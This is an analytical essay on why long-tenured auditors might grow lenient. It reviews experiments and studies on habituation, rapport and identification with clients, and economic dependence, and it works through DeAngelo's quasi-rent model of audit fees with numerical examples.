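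Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit against it. The judge stressed that his ruling did not determine whether she had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has asked him to reconsider her breach of contract claim, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is pending.

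The allegations about her other papers do not show that anything was wrong with the 2009 data. But the failed replication and Bazerman's withdrawal directly concern the penny-jar result, and they are reason enough not to rely on it.

### An experiment with practising auditors

Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) reported two experiments in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*. In the first, 65 controllers, the senior accountants who oversee a company's financial reporting, and 69 managers studying for executive MBAs had to decide whether to overstate earnings. The researchers varied whether participants had first broken a minor rule, to simulate a slippery slope, and whether the chief financial officer was kind and relaxed about earnings targets or unkind and aggressive about them.

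In the second experiment, auditors assessed the risk of fraud in the same scenario. They rated the risk higher when the finance chief was unkind and aggressive, but the earlier minor breach did not affect their ratings.

The auditors in this experiment read about an executive who had or had not broken a minor rule and then judged that executive's decision. They did not watch a figure worsen over many rounds or approve earlier versions of it. A shifting benchmark needs a series of judgements by the same reviewer, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the idea that habituation makes auditors miss a gradual build-up.

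The auditors were not clearly wrong to ignore the breach, either. In the first experiment, executives under a kind finance chief who had broken the minor rule were as likely to misreport as those who had not. Under an aggressive chief, those who had broken it were less likely to misreport. An auditor who treated the breach as a warning of fraud would have been wrong in that setting. The auditors' mistake was in how they read the finance chief's manner. They saw more danger in an unkind chief, although executives were more willing to overstate earnings for a kind one.

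### Does misconduct build up slowly?

Habituation can hide only problems that grow slowly or are long-standing. If managers usually start cheating with one large step, judging each year's figures against the previous year's would do less harm, because the first false figure would still stand out. Evidence on how people slide into misconduct is therefore relevant, though it does not measure how reviewers respond.

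The evidence is mixed. Nils Köbis and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam devised a game in which students played construction company bosses who could win an auction unfairly by bribing an official. Some could first invite the official to a banquet and later offer a private holiday, while others could offer the holiday straight away. Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher in the second group. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger online version and in one with real prize money. They suggested that people may find one serious act easier to justify than a series, because each further act threatens their view of themselves as honest again.

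*The Slippery Slope* (2015) supports the opposite view. It argues that a series of gradually growing indiscretions can make people less ethical through moral disengagement, in which they make excuses for not applying their own standards to what they do. Rose and colleagues cite an interview study in which most of the senior financial executives who had faced charges of accounting fraud said they had difficulty identifying when their misreporting began, which also suggests a slow start. People accused of fraud have a reason to say they drifted into it, but their accounts suggest that at least some auditors see a long series of small changes before a large fraud comes to light.

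### How much support is left

Research on vision better supports one part of the argument. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Simons's work, Gino and Bazerman noted that people often fail to notice gradual changes right in front of them. But a viewer who misses a slow change in a picture usually has no earlier version to check, whereas an auditor with nine years of accounts on file could catch the falling reserve by comparing the figures. Habituation in an audit would have to involve never making that comparison, or making it and seeing nothing wrong.

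The specific claim that a gradual build-up makes reviewers more lenient has little experimental support left. The step-by-step account is coherent, and it explains how an honest and careful partner could approve the thin reserve. But the penny-jar studies were its most direct test, and one of them failed to replicate when Bazerman helped repeat it. The experiment with practising auditors did not expose them to gradual change.

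The failed replication does not show that long-serving auditors are immune to habituation. It repeated an experiment in which participants made 16 judgements in one sitting, whereas an audit partner reviews a client's accounts once a year and has time to forget the details in between. That delay might make her rely more on last year's file or help her see the accounts afresh. Records of government inspectors who visit the same sites for years cover a more realistic period and remove the client's fee as a possible cause.

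## Does rapport soften judgement when no fee is at stake?

Rapport is easier to study in a laboratory than habituation, because two strangers can become friendly in a few minutes. The experimenter can also pay the participants, so those playing auditors don't depend on a client for fees. If rapport still makes them more lenient, neither fees nor long exposure can explain the effect.

### How trust and identification could work

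Trust can change what an auditor believes. The machinery maker's partner has to decide whether a 3% reserve is too small, and she has both the evidence in the file and her opinion of the finance director. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, combines the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the partner finds evidence that is twice as probable if the reserve is too small as it is if the reserve is adequate. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weak evidence. With a finance director she has just met, she might start at even odds and end up 67% sure that the reserve is too small. With one she has trusted for nine years, she might start at 20% and end up at 33%. If she demands bank records whenever the probability is above half, she would demand them only from the new director. With a likelihood ratio of 100, she would end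 up 99% sure in the first case and 96% sure in the second, and would demand records from both.

A reviewer's trust in a finance director she has dealt with for nine years may be reasonable. *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients* (Aschauer, Fink and colleagues, 2017) describes a knowledge-based form of trust that grows as people test each other over time. If she has checked his answers over those years and found them true, she has good evidence about him. Plausible answers that she simply accepted should reassure her much less.

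Identification, the feeling of belonging to the same group as someone, can make her lenient without changing what she believes. As Hornok (2019), in *The Effect of Auditors’ Informal Communication in the Audit Environment*, explains, social identity theory holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and favour fellow members. A partner who sees the finance director as one of her own may worry more about accusing him wrongly. If p is the probability that the reserve is too small, she should challenge it when:

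p × cost of missing an error > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong accusation

If the two mistakes seem equally bad, she challenges him when p is above 50%. If a wrong accusation seems three times as bad, she challenges him only when p is above 75%, so she lets the reserve pass even though she is 67% sure it is too small.

Either way, rapport should matter mostly when the evidence leaves room for doubt.

### The marble experiment

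In *Prompting the Benefit of the Doubt*, Steven Kachelmeier and Ben Van Landuyt (2017) tested this with students. Before explaining the main task, they had participants spend five minutes on general-knowledge questions, either alone or in pairs, which gave the pairs a chance to form a modest bond. Everyone then moved to an individual computer for a game between a "reporter" and an "auditor". Those who had worked in pairs kept the same partner, and the others got a partner they had not worked with.

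The screens described the game in terms of marbles. According to a 2016 presentation of the study by Kachelmeier and Van Landuyt, a reporter started with $15 and added five marbles to an imaginary bag, earning $2 for each red one and nothing for each white one. Red marbles stood for overstatement. The auditor started with $25, received a signal about how many red marbles the reporter had added, and could remove up to that number at a cost of $2 each. Each removal carried a 60% chance that the reporter would lose $3.

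The auditor also faced a possible $15 penalty, similar to a fine or legal settlement. Each red marble she left in the bag made the penalty more likely. The last two columns of the table follow from the first two.

| Red marbles left | Chance of the penalty | Expected penalty | Expected saving from removing one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $0.75 | none left to remove |
| 1 | 20% | $3.00 | $2.25 |
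| 2 | 35% | $5.25 | $2.25 |
| 3 | 55% | $8.25 | $3.00 |
| 4 | 75% | $11.25 | $3.00 |
| 5 | 95% | $14.25 | $3.00 |

Removing a marble always saved more, on average, than the $2 it cost. An auditor who cared only about her average earnings would therefore remove as many as the signal allowed. The reporter did not pay her and could not replace her, so she earned nothing extra by keeping him happy.

One part of the design varied the quality of the evidence. In the certainty condition, the signal gave the exact number of red marbles the reporter had added. In the uncertainty condition, the bag already held five red and five white marbles, and the signal was strong but not conclusive evidence of what the reporter had done. Each auditor stated how many marbles she would remove for each possible signal.

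The table shows how the bond affected the number of marbles that auditors removed. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the bond had no effect.

| Signal | Effect of the bond under certainty | Effect of the bond under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Five red marbles | No detectable difference (p > 0.50) | Fewer removed (p < 0.01) |
| All possible signals together | No detectable difference (p > 0.50) | Fewer removed (p = 0.03) |

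Uncertainty alone did not make auditors more lenient either. Adjustments fell only when auditors had both a bond with the reporter and some doubt about what he had done. Auditors who were certain what he had done still removed fewer marbles than they should have on average, but those with a bond did no worse than those without one. A simple wish to do a friend a favour would not easily explain this, since an auditor who wanted to spare the reporter the $3 charge could also have done so when she was certain.

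Reporters also added fewer red marbles when they had worked with the auditor beforehand (p = 0.04), so bonded auditors might have been right to remove fewer. Kachelmeier and Van Landuyt checked this using Bayes' rule, allowing for both what the auditors expected and what the reporters actually did, and found that bonded auditors still took on more risk of the penalty. Greater trust in the reporter therefore does not fully explain their leniency, and something like the higher bar for accusing a friend may also play a part.

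This is good evidence that rapport alone can soften judgement, because five minutes of trivia involves neither a fee to protect nor years of exposure. It also suggests that in a real audit, a friendly partner should be about as strict as a stranger over a bank balance that she can confirm, but softer on the machinery maker's reserve, which depends on a forecast of which customers will pay. However, the participants were students with no professional training, and the bond was only minutes old, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for an audit partner.

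*Does Auditor Assurance of Client Prosocial Activities Affect Subsequent Reporter-Auditor Negotiations?*, a later study by the same researchers and a colleague (Douthit, Kachelmeier and Van Landuyt), suggests something similar. Auditors first checked a reporter's good works and then negotiated with him over a financial figure. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Social Responsibility Audits Can Bias Financial Ones*, the good works were correct trivia answers, each worth a $2 donation to charity. The negotiated figures favoured the reporter only when the check had involved working together, although reporters still reported more aggressively when it had not. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is weaker than one within a single experiment.

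### When the auditor and manager can talk

Hornok's longer experiment put 126 accounting students in pairs, each with an auditor and a manager. The pairs stayed together for 15 rounds, and the manager could not dismiss the auditor. In some sessions, the two could chat electronically for 45 seconds at the start of each of the first ten rounds. In every round, the manager chose conservative or aggressive reporting and sent the auditor a message, true or false, about the choice. The auditor rated the message's honesty and chose a high-effort or low-effort audit.

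| Average over the game | With chat | Without chat |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's rating of the manager's honesty | 74.97 | 54.95 |
| Share of audits done with low effort | 74% | 47% |
| Share of the manager's messages that were honest | 69% | 63% |
| Share of reports that were conservative | 51% | 52% |

Auditors who could chat with their managers trusted them much more and checked them less, though the managers' conduct hardly differed. Hornok argues that the bond made managers more honest, but in her model the chat also had a direct effect that reduced honesty, and the overall difference in honesty was not statistically significant.

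It is less clear that the trusting auditors made a mistake. If c is the chance that the manager reports conservatively, Hornok's payoffs give an auditor the following average number of points per round:

low effort = 3.7 + 3.6c

high effort = 5.4 − 0.8c

Low effort earns an auditor more points whenever managers report conservatively more than about 39% of the time. They did so 51% of the time, so low effort earned about 5.5 points a round and high effort about 5.0. By this measure, the auditors who could not chat were too cautious. But low-effort audits detected only 10% of misstatements, while high-effort audits detected 90%. In a real audit, investors who rely on the accounts would bear much of the losses from missed misstatements, and the game had no investors.

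The chat also gave managers a chance to make promises, so its effect may not be due to liking alone. Hornok measured the bond in a questionnaire after the game, so some auditors may have reported feeling closer to their partners because their rounds had gone well. The marble experiment avoids both problems because the friendly contact ended before participants learned about the game.

### Do practising auditors identify with their clients?

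Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed 252 practising auditors for *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position. More experienced auditors and those who identified more with their profession were less likely to do so.

The survey shows that real auditors form these attachments, but it cannot rule out economic dependence as a cause. An auditor may give way because she identifies with the client, or she may come to identify with the client because her career depends on it. She may also identify with a client because she has found its judgements sound.

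Tim Bauer's experiments address some of these problems by varying identification directly. In *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (2015), the auditors had no history with the client. Those who identified more strongly with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. The effect disappeared when Bauer made the auditors more conscious of their professional identity, which also made them more sceptical.

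In his doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors an ambiguous task and an unambiguous one. In the ambiguous task, auditors who identified more with the client agreed with it more, but again only when he had not heightened their professional identity. The results for the unambiguous task were inconclusive. This broadly matches the marble experiment, this time with professionals, although an inconclusive result is weaker than evidence of no effect.

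In the thesis, unlike in Bamber and Iyer's survey, auditors with a stronger professional identity did not agree less with the client, even when that identity was on their minds. Auditors agreed less when their professional identity was heightened at the time of the judgement. Contact with colleagues may not be enough to heighten it. Some of Hornok's auditors could also chat with one another and formed bonds, but their bond with the manager still affected how honest they thought he was just as much. Her game made no reference to the audit profession, so it tested friendship among peers, not professional identity.

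A client's manner can also sway auditors. Svanberg, Öhman and Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 practising auditors in Sweden and found that they were less objective when the client's leaders had a "transformational" style, which broadly means inspiring others to follow a vision. Auditors' identification with the client accounted for only part of this effect.

But pressure from the client can backfire. According to the Smith School of Business' *Auditors' Dilemma*, a study of German auditors found that they proposed smaller adjustments under stronger explicit pressure, until they felt it threatened their self-image as independent professionals. Then they proposed larger ones. Auditors with more affinity for the client were also more sensitive to the intensity of the pressure. A finance director who relies on a friendly auditor's goodwill may therefore lose it by pushing too hard.

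### Does identification grow with tenure?

Rapport can explain why long-serving auditors become lenient only if it grows over the years. The most direct evidence that it does comes from *The Effects of Auditor Tenure and Predictability of The Client’s Information Environment*, a laboratory experiment presented in October 2021, in which longer tenure allowed the bond between auditor and client to strengthen.

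In the tenure experiment, auditors with a stronger bond made more accurate estimates when the client's information was less predictable, and less accurate ones when it was more predictable. This does not necessarily contradict the marble experiment, in which rapport did harm only under uncertainty, because the marble experiment measured how much auditors corrected, while the tenure experiment measured how close their estimates came to the truth.

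How well past figures predict the answer may explain both results. When they are a poor guide, an auditor may need to learn things that only the client knows, and a good relationship could help her get and use that information. When they are a good guide, the client has less to add, and the bond may lead her to give his view too much weight. In the marble game, the reporter had a choice to conceal but no useful knowledge to share with the auditor. The machinery maker is closer to the predictable case. Its customers pay no more reliably than before, so the old 6% reserve is a better guide than the finance director's optimism.

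People can identify with a client without long tenure. Bauer's participants had never dealt with the client before, yet shared values made them more agreeable. He concludes that changing the partner or the firm may not solve the problem, since a newcomer can also quickly identify with a client. Rotation would reset a bond that had grown over the years, but not one based on a shared background or outlook.

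Bauer's results show that identification can arise from shared values alone, without a larger client or fee. Establishing whether it also grows with a client's importance is harder, because a partner probably spends more time with her biggest client. A survey could compare auditors who have served equally long and had similar amounts of contact with their clients, but whose clients supply very different shares of their income. If those with the bigger clients identified more strongly, money would be creating some of the rapport.

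The kind of attachment matters too. In *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, Herda and Lavelle found that an auditor's sense of oneness with a client and her commitment to it had opposite effects on objectivity. A survey that measures only how close auditors feel to their clients could combine the two and show no effect.

### What trust can add to an audit

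Some researchers argue that the auditing profession is wrong to treat trust as a threat to scepticism. Aschauer and colleagues surveyed 233 pairs of auditors and client managers in Germany in 2012. Each auditor rated how far they trusted the manager's integrity and goodwill, and each manager rated how sceptical the auditor was. Managers gave higher scepticism ratings to auditors who trusted them more, even after the researchers adjusted for audit firm tenure, the sale of other services and several other factors.

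The result makes sense if scepticism means asking questions and waiting for evidence, rather than presuming the client is dishonest. In interviews with seven auditors and five people from client companies, one auditor said that "when you like someone, it is easier to say that something is wrong". One finance chief attributed a loss of scepticism to the auditor's "staleness", and a chief executive said an auditor had allowed more leeway because of economic dependence. These last two comments are close to the report's other two causes, habituation and economic dependence, but they are the views of individual clients.

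However, a client's rating is a poor measure of how strict an audit was. A manager who gets on well with the auditor may rate her highly on everything, and he cannot easily know which problems she missed or which explanations she should have questioned. The machinery maker's finance director might sincerely describe the partner as sceptical because she asked about the reserve, even though she then accepted his answer. Scepticism could also lead to trust, since an auditor who has examined a client thoroughly and found it honest has good reason to trust it. Aschauer and colleagues show that auditors can be trusting and still seem sceptical to their clients, but not that trust leaves their judgement unchanged.

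The case that rapport helps auditors find problems is stronger for rapport with the client's staff. In *Audit firm tenure, auditor familiarity, and trust*, Wilson, McNellis and Latham (2018) used an experiment to separate the audit firm's years with a client from employees' familiarity with the audit team. Familiarity increased trust, and greater trust made employees more willing to report fraud. The experiment measured intentions, and real whistleblowers risk their jobs. Still, a credit clerk who knows that the big customers have promised nothing may be more likely to say so to an auditor she has met several times than to a stranger.

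Rapport may be less useful with senior managers. In one of the two experiments by Rimkus, rapport made client managers more cooperative with an auditor collecting evidence when she was their equal in status, but not when she ranked below them. Junior auditors collect much of the evidence in an audit, so a friendly relationship with a finance director may not gain them much cooperation.

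## How does dependence on a paying client arise, and does it grow with time?

An auditor depends on a paying client only if the fee includes a quasi-rent, a surplus over the cost she would avoid by dropping the client. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained how this surplus can survive competition, even though rival firms offering to do the work for less should remove it. Researchers still start from her argument.

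### Why a client is worth more once an auditor has it

When a client changes auditors, the new auditor spends K learning the client's business, and the client spends S choosing her and explaining its systems. Performing each audit costs A, on top of these one-off costs. Suppose an auditor charges F₁ in her first year and F in every later year, and the interest rate is r.

In a simple version of the model, the client stays as long as its current auditor charges no more than a newcomer's first fee plus the cost of switching. The later years cancel out, because the newcomer would soon be the incumbent and charge F as well. The highest fee an incumbent can charge is therefore:

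F = F₁ + S

Competition for new clients determines F₁. Rival firms know what the winner will earn later, so they cut the first fee until the loss in the first year equals the present value of all the later surpluses:

A + K − F₁ = (F − A) / r

Replacing F₁ with F − S and rearranging gives the yearly quasi-rent:

F − A = (K + S) × r / (1 + r)

Suppose it costs a new auditor 40 to learn the business and the client 10 to switch, each audit costs 100, and the interest rate is 10%. The quasi-rent is then about 4.5 a year.

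| | Fee | Cost | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 94.5 | 140 | −45.5 |
| Each later year | 104.5 | 100 | +4.5 |

Winning this client is worth nothing on balance, because the first-year loss cancels out the later gains. But once the auditor has finished the first audit, she cannot recover that loss, and only the gains remain. At the start of the second year, those gains are worth 50, including that year's surplus. This amount is her stake in keeping the client, and it equals K + S at any interest rate.

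Accountants call a first fee below cost "low-balling". If regulators banned it, the auditor in this model would become more dependent on the client. A newcomer would have to charge at least 140, so the incumbent could charge 150 before the client had any reason to leave, and her yearly surplus would rise from 4.5 to 50. The discount itself gives her no reason to please the client, since she has already lost that money whatever she reports. Moore and colleagues cite some evidence that low-balling makes auditors more willing to give way to clients, but note that other researchers, including DeAngelo, disagree.

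It is unclear how common discounts are. Many studies report them, but Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, found significant bias in how those studies tested for them. In a year when a company changes auditors, the old and new firms usually both do interim procedures, the testing done before the year ends. A fee figure that covers only one of the two firms would look low even if neither had offered a discount. Even without a discount, an auditor can have a stake in keeping the client, because the incumbent keeps any future surplus that rivals do not bid away.

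In the model, the auditor's stake appears as soon as the first audit is over and then stays at 50. If the machinery maker's partner accepted the thin reserve only to protect the fee, she would have had as much reason to do so in her second year as in her ninth. Such dependence can explain why an auditor is lenient, but not why she becomes more lenient over many years. That would require the stake to grow or something else to change.

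### Does the surplus grow?

An auditor's financial stake in a client would grow if fees rose while the cost of the audit fell. CFO's *Should length of tenure for a company's auditor make a difference* describes a study, co-written by an academic named Ghosh, that looked for this pattern. It found that the Big Four charged a sizable premium that increased with audit firm tenure, while smaller firms did not. It also found that audits took less effort as tenure lengthened. The study measured cost by audit delay, the number of days between the end of the client's financial year and the date of the audit report.

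If fees rise and costs fall, the quasi-rent must be growing. Ghosh attributed the result to weak competition and a lack of low-balling among the Big Four. He was mainly concerned about the independence of firms that earn rising fees and expect to keep their clients for a long time.

Audit delay is a poor measure of cost, however. A firm can finish sooner by assigning more people, which may not save money. The delay can also shorten because the client closes its books faster or the regulator moves the filing deadline. Hours would be a better measure, and *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses data from the American audit regulator to study both hours and fees over a partner's term.

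Measuring audit hours would still leave a more serious problem. A shorter audit may mean that an experienced team reaches the same level of assurance with less work, which is the study's interpretation, or that habituation or rapport has led the team to ask fewer awkward questions. A fall in audit delay cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Hospitality Net's *The Price of Auditor Experience* suggests that fees may rise over a long relationship with a partner because her knowledge of the client becomes more valuable. A client might then be paying more for a better audit. In *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018) note mixed evidence from earlier research on whether higher fees buy better audits. They propose separating the premium that a particular auditor commands from other reasons for a high fee.

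But knowledge that makes an auditor more useful also makes her harder to replace, so it can increase her stake even if the client is getting good value. If the client in the example became so complicated that a newcomer would have to spend 80 rather than 40 on learning its business, the same formula would give the incumbent a surplus of about 8.2 a year and a stake of 90. An auditor might therefore become more dependent on a growing company over time, while her stake in a stable one would barely change. Comparing long-serving auditors of growing and stable companies would be a better test of dependence than comparing auditors with short and long tenure.

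### What happens when researchers change the incentive?

It is hard to tell from data on real fees whether a stake makes auditors lenient, because the auditors with the largest stakes also differ in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the incentives in laboratory markets. *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and "Lowballing"* was one of the first studies to test the theory this way. It attributes the lack of earlier tests mainly to missing field data on important variables.

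In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) had participants play managers and auditors under four sets of rules. One set left managers free to keep or replace their auditors, another required them to retain the auditor for a time, a third required rotation, and the fourth required both retention and rotation. Auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour under the two sets that required rotation. Required retention alone, which protected auditors from dismissal for a time, was less effective.

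The quasi-rent model can explain why rotation would help. If an auditor must leave after ten years and her yearly surplus stays at 4.5, her stake is about 29 at the start of the second year, 19 when she has five audits left, and 4.5 when she has one left. Fees would probably change too, since she would have less time to recover her first-year loss. Compulsory rotation could still help distinguish dependence from habituation, because dependence alone should make an auditor stricter as her term runs out, while habituation and growing rapport should make her more lenient until she leaves.

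When rotation was not compulsory, many managers in Dopuch's experiment kept the same auditor for several periods, and these long relationships led to more favourable reports. The auditors may have been protecting future income, but they may also have been returning a favour or adjusting to a partner they had come to know. Managers in established relationships also invested more, so ending those relationships through rotation could reduce investment as well as bias.

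Kendall Bowlin and colleagues concluded from a later experiment that compulsory rotation could instead weaken scepticism. According to Accounting Today's *Study Questions Impact of Audit Firm Rotation on Auditor Skepticism*, students played 20 rounds with either fixed or changing partners, without knowing that their roles represented auditors and managers. A cheaper audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager reported conservatively and her worst if he did not, according to IFAC, the international federation of accountants' organisations. She therefore had to guess what he would do, rather than please him.

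The two results may be compatible. Rotation may reduce bias where the client controls the auditor's future income, but do harm where the auditor's main task is to judge a manager's behaviour and a newcomer knows less about him. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation. If it is right, Dopuch's result is better evidence for economic dependence than for the idea that a newcomer sees things more clearly.

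In Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike's 2004 laboratory markets, auditors violated independence less often when investors hired them than when managers did. Changing who hires the auditor tests dependence more directly than rotation does, because an auditor hired by investors still has future income to protect, but now has reason to be strict in order to protect it.

In *The effects of performance-based profit-sharing schemes and client pressure*, Das, Chong and colleagues report an experiment on how audit firms pay their auditors. They asked 95 experienced auditors, mostly American, to imagine being the partner in charge of auditing an electronics company. The company had set aside $2 million for stock it might be unable to sell, but the audit team thought it should have set aside $7 million. The company was discussing a merger and did not want to report a lower profit.

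Some participants read that partners' bonuses came from their local office's profits, and others read that they came from the whole national firm's profits. The researchers also varied the pressure from the client. In one version, the finance chief told the audit manager that a successful merger would probably bring the audit firm a much higher fee, and that cutting the profit would probably lead the company to appoint a new auditor. In the other version, the partner had the impression that these things might happen. All participants read that the finance chief had been cooperative in earlier years and that the two sides worked well together.

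Each participant then gave the lowest allowance they would accept. Under explicit pressure, those whose bonus depended on the local office were more willing to waive the correction than those whose bonus depended on the whole firm. Since everyone read about the same history and good relationship, habituation and rapport cannot easily explain the difference. However, the money was imaginary, and the researchers recruited participants anonymously through an online panel. The answers show what auditors say they would do, which may differ from what they do when a real client threatens to leave.

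The experiment also shows why a partner's stake in a client can differ so much from the firm's. A partner whose bonus comes from a small local pool gets much of the benefit of keeping a client, while the whole partnership shares the damage from a scandal. Widening the pool reduces her share of the benefit without changing anything about the client.

### Do auditors go easy on their most important clients?

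If dependence weakens audits, auditors should be most lenient with the clients they can least afford to lose, even when they have served all their clients for the same number of years. But important clients are also dangerous to get wrong. An auditor who considers only her own interests should give way when:

increased chance of losing the client if she insists × stake > chance of exposure if she gives way × loss if exposed

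Suppose insisting on a correction makes a reviewer 40 percentage points more likely to lose a client worth 50, an expected loss of 20. If she gives way, there is a 4% chance that the error will come to light and drive away 2% of the firm's other clients, each also worth 50. A firm with 1,000 other clients would then lose 20 of them, worth 1,000 in total. Her expected loss from giving way is therefore 40, so she does better by insisting. At a firm with 20 other clients, the expected loss is only 0.8, so she does better by giving way. This is the usual argument that reputation restrains large firms. Lawsuits add to that restraint because a large client's investors can claim much larger damages.

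In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) tested these competing pressures using the 1996 accounts of American companies. They argued that researchers should look at local offices, which win the clients and sign the reports. Even the largest client of a Big Five firm, one of the five leading audit firms at the time, accounted for less than 0.2% of the combined sales of all the firm's clients. At the average local office, a client accounted for around 8% of the combined sales of that office's clients. People in a local office could therefore lose their jobs if a big client left, even if the loss made little difference to the firm.

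The researchers found no sign that auditors favoured important clients. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative operating cash flow, those that made up a larger share of an audit office's clientele were slightly more likely to receive a going-concern opinion. The regression implies that a client with a share ten percentage points larger had about 13% higher odds of receiving one, although the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). In a wider sample of 4,952 companies, the same difference in share was associated with abnormal accruals that were lower by about 0.4% of the company's assets, compared with an average of 8.7%. The researchers found no relationship between a client's importance to the whole firm and going-concern opinions.

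However, their measure of importance was crude. They estimated a client's share of an office's fees from the natural logarithm of its sales, which shrinks the differences between clients. A company with sales of $1 billion counts only one and a half times as much as a company with sales of $10 million. The measure therefore depends heavily on how many listed clients an office has, and a high value may reflect a small office more than a dominant client. The results held when the researchers left out the very smallest and largest offices, but that does not fix the problem. If big clients really pay far more than small ones, the researchers could easily have missed favours to the few that pay the most.

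The paper also played a part in a political dispute over consulting. By 1999, the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenues and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, according to Moore and colleagues, so an audit client could be worth much more than its audit fee. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, proposed banning firms from selling many of these services to their audit clients, and the firms lobbied hard against it. Francis, who held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five firms, sent the regulator his paper as evidence that dependence on fees did not make auditors lenient. Studies of consulting fees themselves reached conflicting conclusions about whether they biased audits.

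If reputation and lawsuits restrain large firms, dependence should be easier to find in small firms and where lawsuits are less of a threat. Zhang (2011) found this in *Three Essays in Audit Quality*. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which raised the expected penalties for failed audits, clients who supplied more of a smaller firm's revenue had higher abnormal accruals. This association was strongest among the smallest firms and disappeared after the law took effect. The Big Four did not show it in either period. The law also changed other things, including how regulators supervise auditors, so Zhang's comparison cannot show that the threat of lawsuits was the reason. But habituation is hard to reconcile with these results, because the law would not have made auditors less familiar with their clients.

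Zhang also found that dependence did not affect going-concern opinions before or after the law. This suggests that auditors who depend on a client are more likely to accept a debatable estimate than to keep quiet about a possible collapse, because a collapse would soon expose their silence. Researchers who study only going-concern opinions may therefore miss the most damaging effects of dependence.

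Ghosh found that the surplus grows with tenure at the Big Four but not at smaller firms, while Zhang found leniency towards important clients only at smaller firms. If both are right, the stake grows at the firms that seem best able to resist its influence. A growing stake is therefore unlikely to explain any gradual decline in audits by large firms, unless it affects individual partners in ways that don't show up in firm-level data.

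Individual partners might be a better place to look for dependence, since losing one major client can damage a partner's career. Laitinen and Laitinen (2018), in *Economic bonding, auditor safeguard and audit quality*, review the few studies at this level. Chen and others (2010) found that auditors in China were less likely to issue a modified opinion (anything other than a clean one) to clients who were important to them personally. The client's importance to the office or the firm made no difference. Chi and others (2010) found no such effect, and neither did Hardies and others (2012) in Belgium.

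The Belgian researchers chose a setting where auditors should be more likely to do clients favours. They argued that auditors of private companies with few shareholders, in a country with little risk of lawsuits, have less reason to fear for their reputations and more reason to hold on to clients. They found no leniency there, which counts against the idea that only the threat of lawsuits keeps auditors honest.

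Laitinen and Laitinen studied regular peer reviews of 264 auditors in Finland, where tax records show how much each auditor earns. If anything, auditors did slightly better work for larger clients, though the evidence was weak. Larger Finnish companies must hire from the more qualified of two tiers of auditors, so training could explain some of the difference. The researchers suggest that income from an auditor's own investments can protect her from pressure, which is plausible but hard to show in a sample with so little sign of auditors giving in to it.

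All these studies compare clients of different importance rather than different tenure, which helps to separate dependence from habituation. They separate dependence less well from rapport, since an auditor probably spends more time with her biggest clients. They also measure the net effect of two opposing forces, so an auditor who is tempted by a large fee but afraid of a large lawsuit may look the same as one who is indifferent to both.

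### Can money bias an auditor without her noticing?

The calculations so far assume that the auditor sees the error and consciously weighs what she would gain and lose before deciding whether to report it. Moore and colleagues accept that some auditors are corrupt, but think that self-interest usually biases sincere auditors without their noticing, a process they call moral seduction. Bazerman, one of Moore's co-authors, later withdrew his support for the penny-jar paper, but the moral seduction argument draws on other research.

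Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people on different sides of a dispute read the same material, reached conclusions that favoured their own side, and believed they were being fair. They also cite studies in which professionals, including accountants, showed similar biases. Their article is a theoretical argument and reports no new experiment.

An auditor's job may make the bias worse. Research cited by Moore and colleagues suggests that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor mostly approves or rejects figures that managers have prepared. If the machinery maker had asked its audit partner to set the reserve herself, she might never have chosen 3%, but she can accept that figure as reasonable when the finance director proposes it.

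A partner who refuses to accept a client's figure may lose income and standing immediately, while one who accepts it faces a penalty that may come years later or never. Moore and colleagues doubt that the distant threat can offset the immediate one, especially after a 1995 American law reduced accounting firms' liability in securities fraud cases. This is their main reply to the argument that reputation and lawsuits restrain auditors. An individual partner may have less reason to protect the firm's reputation than the firm as a whole does.

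If dependence on a client leads auditors to believe sincerely that the client is right, the usual ways of looking for corruption will miss most of the problem. At hearings in 2000, American regulators wanted an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly given way because of consulting fees. The industry replied that nobody had shown that a single audit had been tainted in this way, and one representative of the profession told the regulators that "we would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being". But an auditor who has convinced herself that the client is right would not write such a memo, and her sincere denial is weak evidence that the money did not affect her.

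Economic dependence is harder to distinguish from psychological causes, such as habituation and trust, when it biases an auditor unconsciously. The bias still comes from money, because she would judge a client's figures differently if someone else paid her. But it changes what she believes, so her audit file would look much like that of a partner who is habituated to the client or trusts it.

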